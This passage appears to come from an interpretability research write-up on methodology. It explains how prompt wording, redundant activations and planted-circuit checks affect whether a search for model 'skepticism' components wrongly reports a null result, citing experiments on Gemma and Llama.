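A model that is able to follow an instruction can appear not to respond to it because of how the prompt is worded. In the abstention study, Gemma initially showed no significant response to the instructed thresholds and abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. The researchers also excluded Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second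 phase, which left too little variation to analyse but doesn't show that Llama's confidence has no effect on its behaviour. Researchers looking for skepticism should likewise try several wordings before concluding that a model has no slope.

When the slope is present but removing single components does nothing, the model may hold copies of the same information elsewhere. In the study of error correction, averaging out the activation at the line break did not detectably change Gemma's ability to catch errors, although restoring that activation had recovered most of the ability when the answer was hidden. The answer's last token seemed to carry the same signal. At layer 27, averaging out that token alone left d′ at 0.82, and averaging out both left it at 0.31. A researcher who removed only the line-break activation and ran no other test would have reported a null result for a position that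 carries useful information.

If doubt comes from many heuristics instead, no group of components will affect doubt on every subject. This would be evidence against a dedicated circuit, but not evidence that the model lacks skepticism, since it would still doubt implausible claims. Developers could still monitor the doubt with a probe, but they would have no single place to strengthen it.

A planted circuit is the best check on the method, provided it resembles what the researchers are looking for. A search that finds one strong artificial component might still miss twenty weak ones with the same total effect. Researchers should plant both versions and report the weakest effect their search reliably detects. If the search can find only components that account for at least 30% of the slope, a null result rules out components of that size but not smaller ones.
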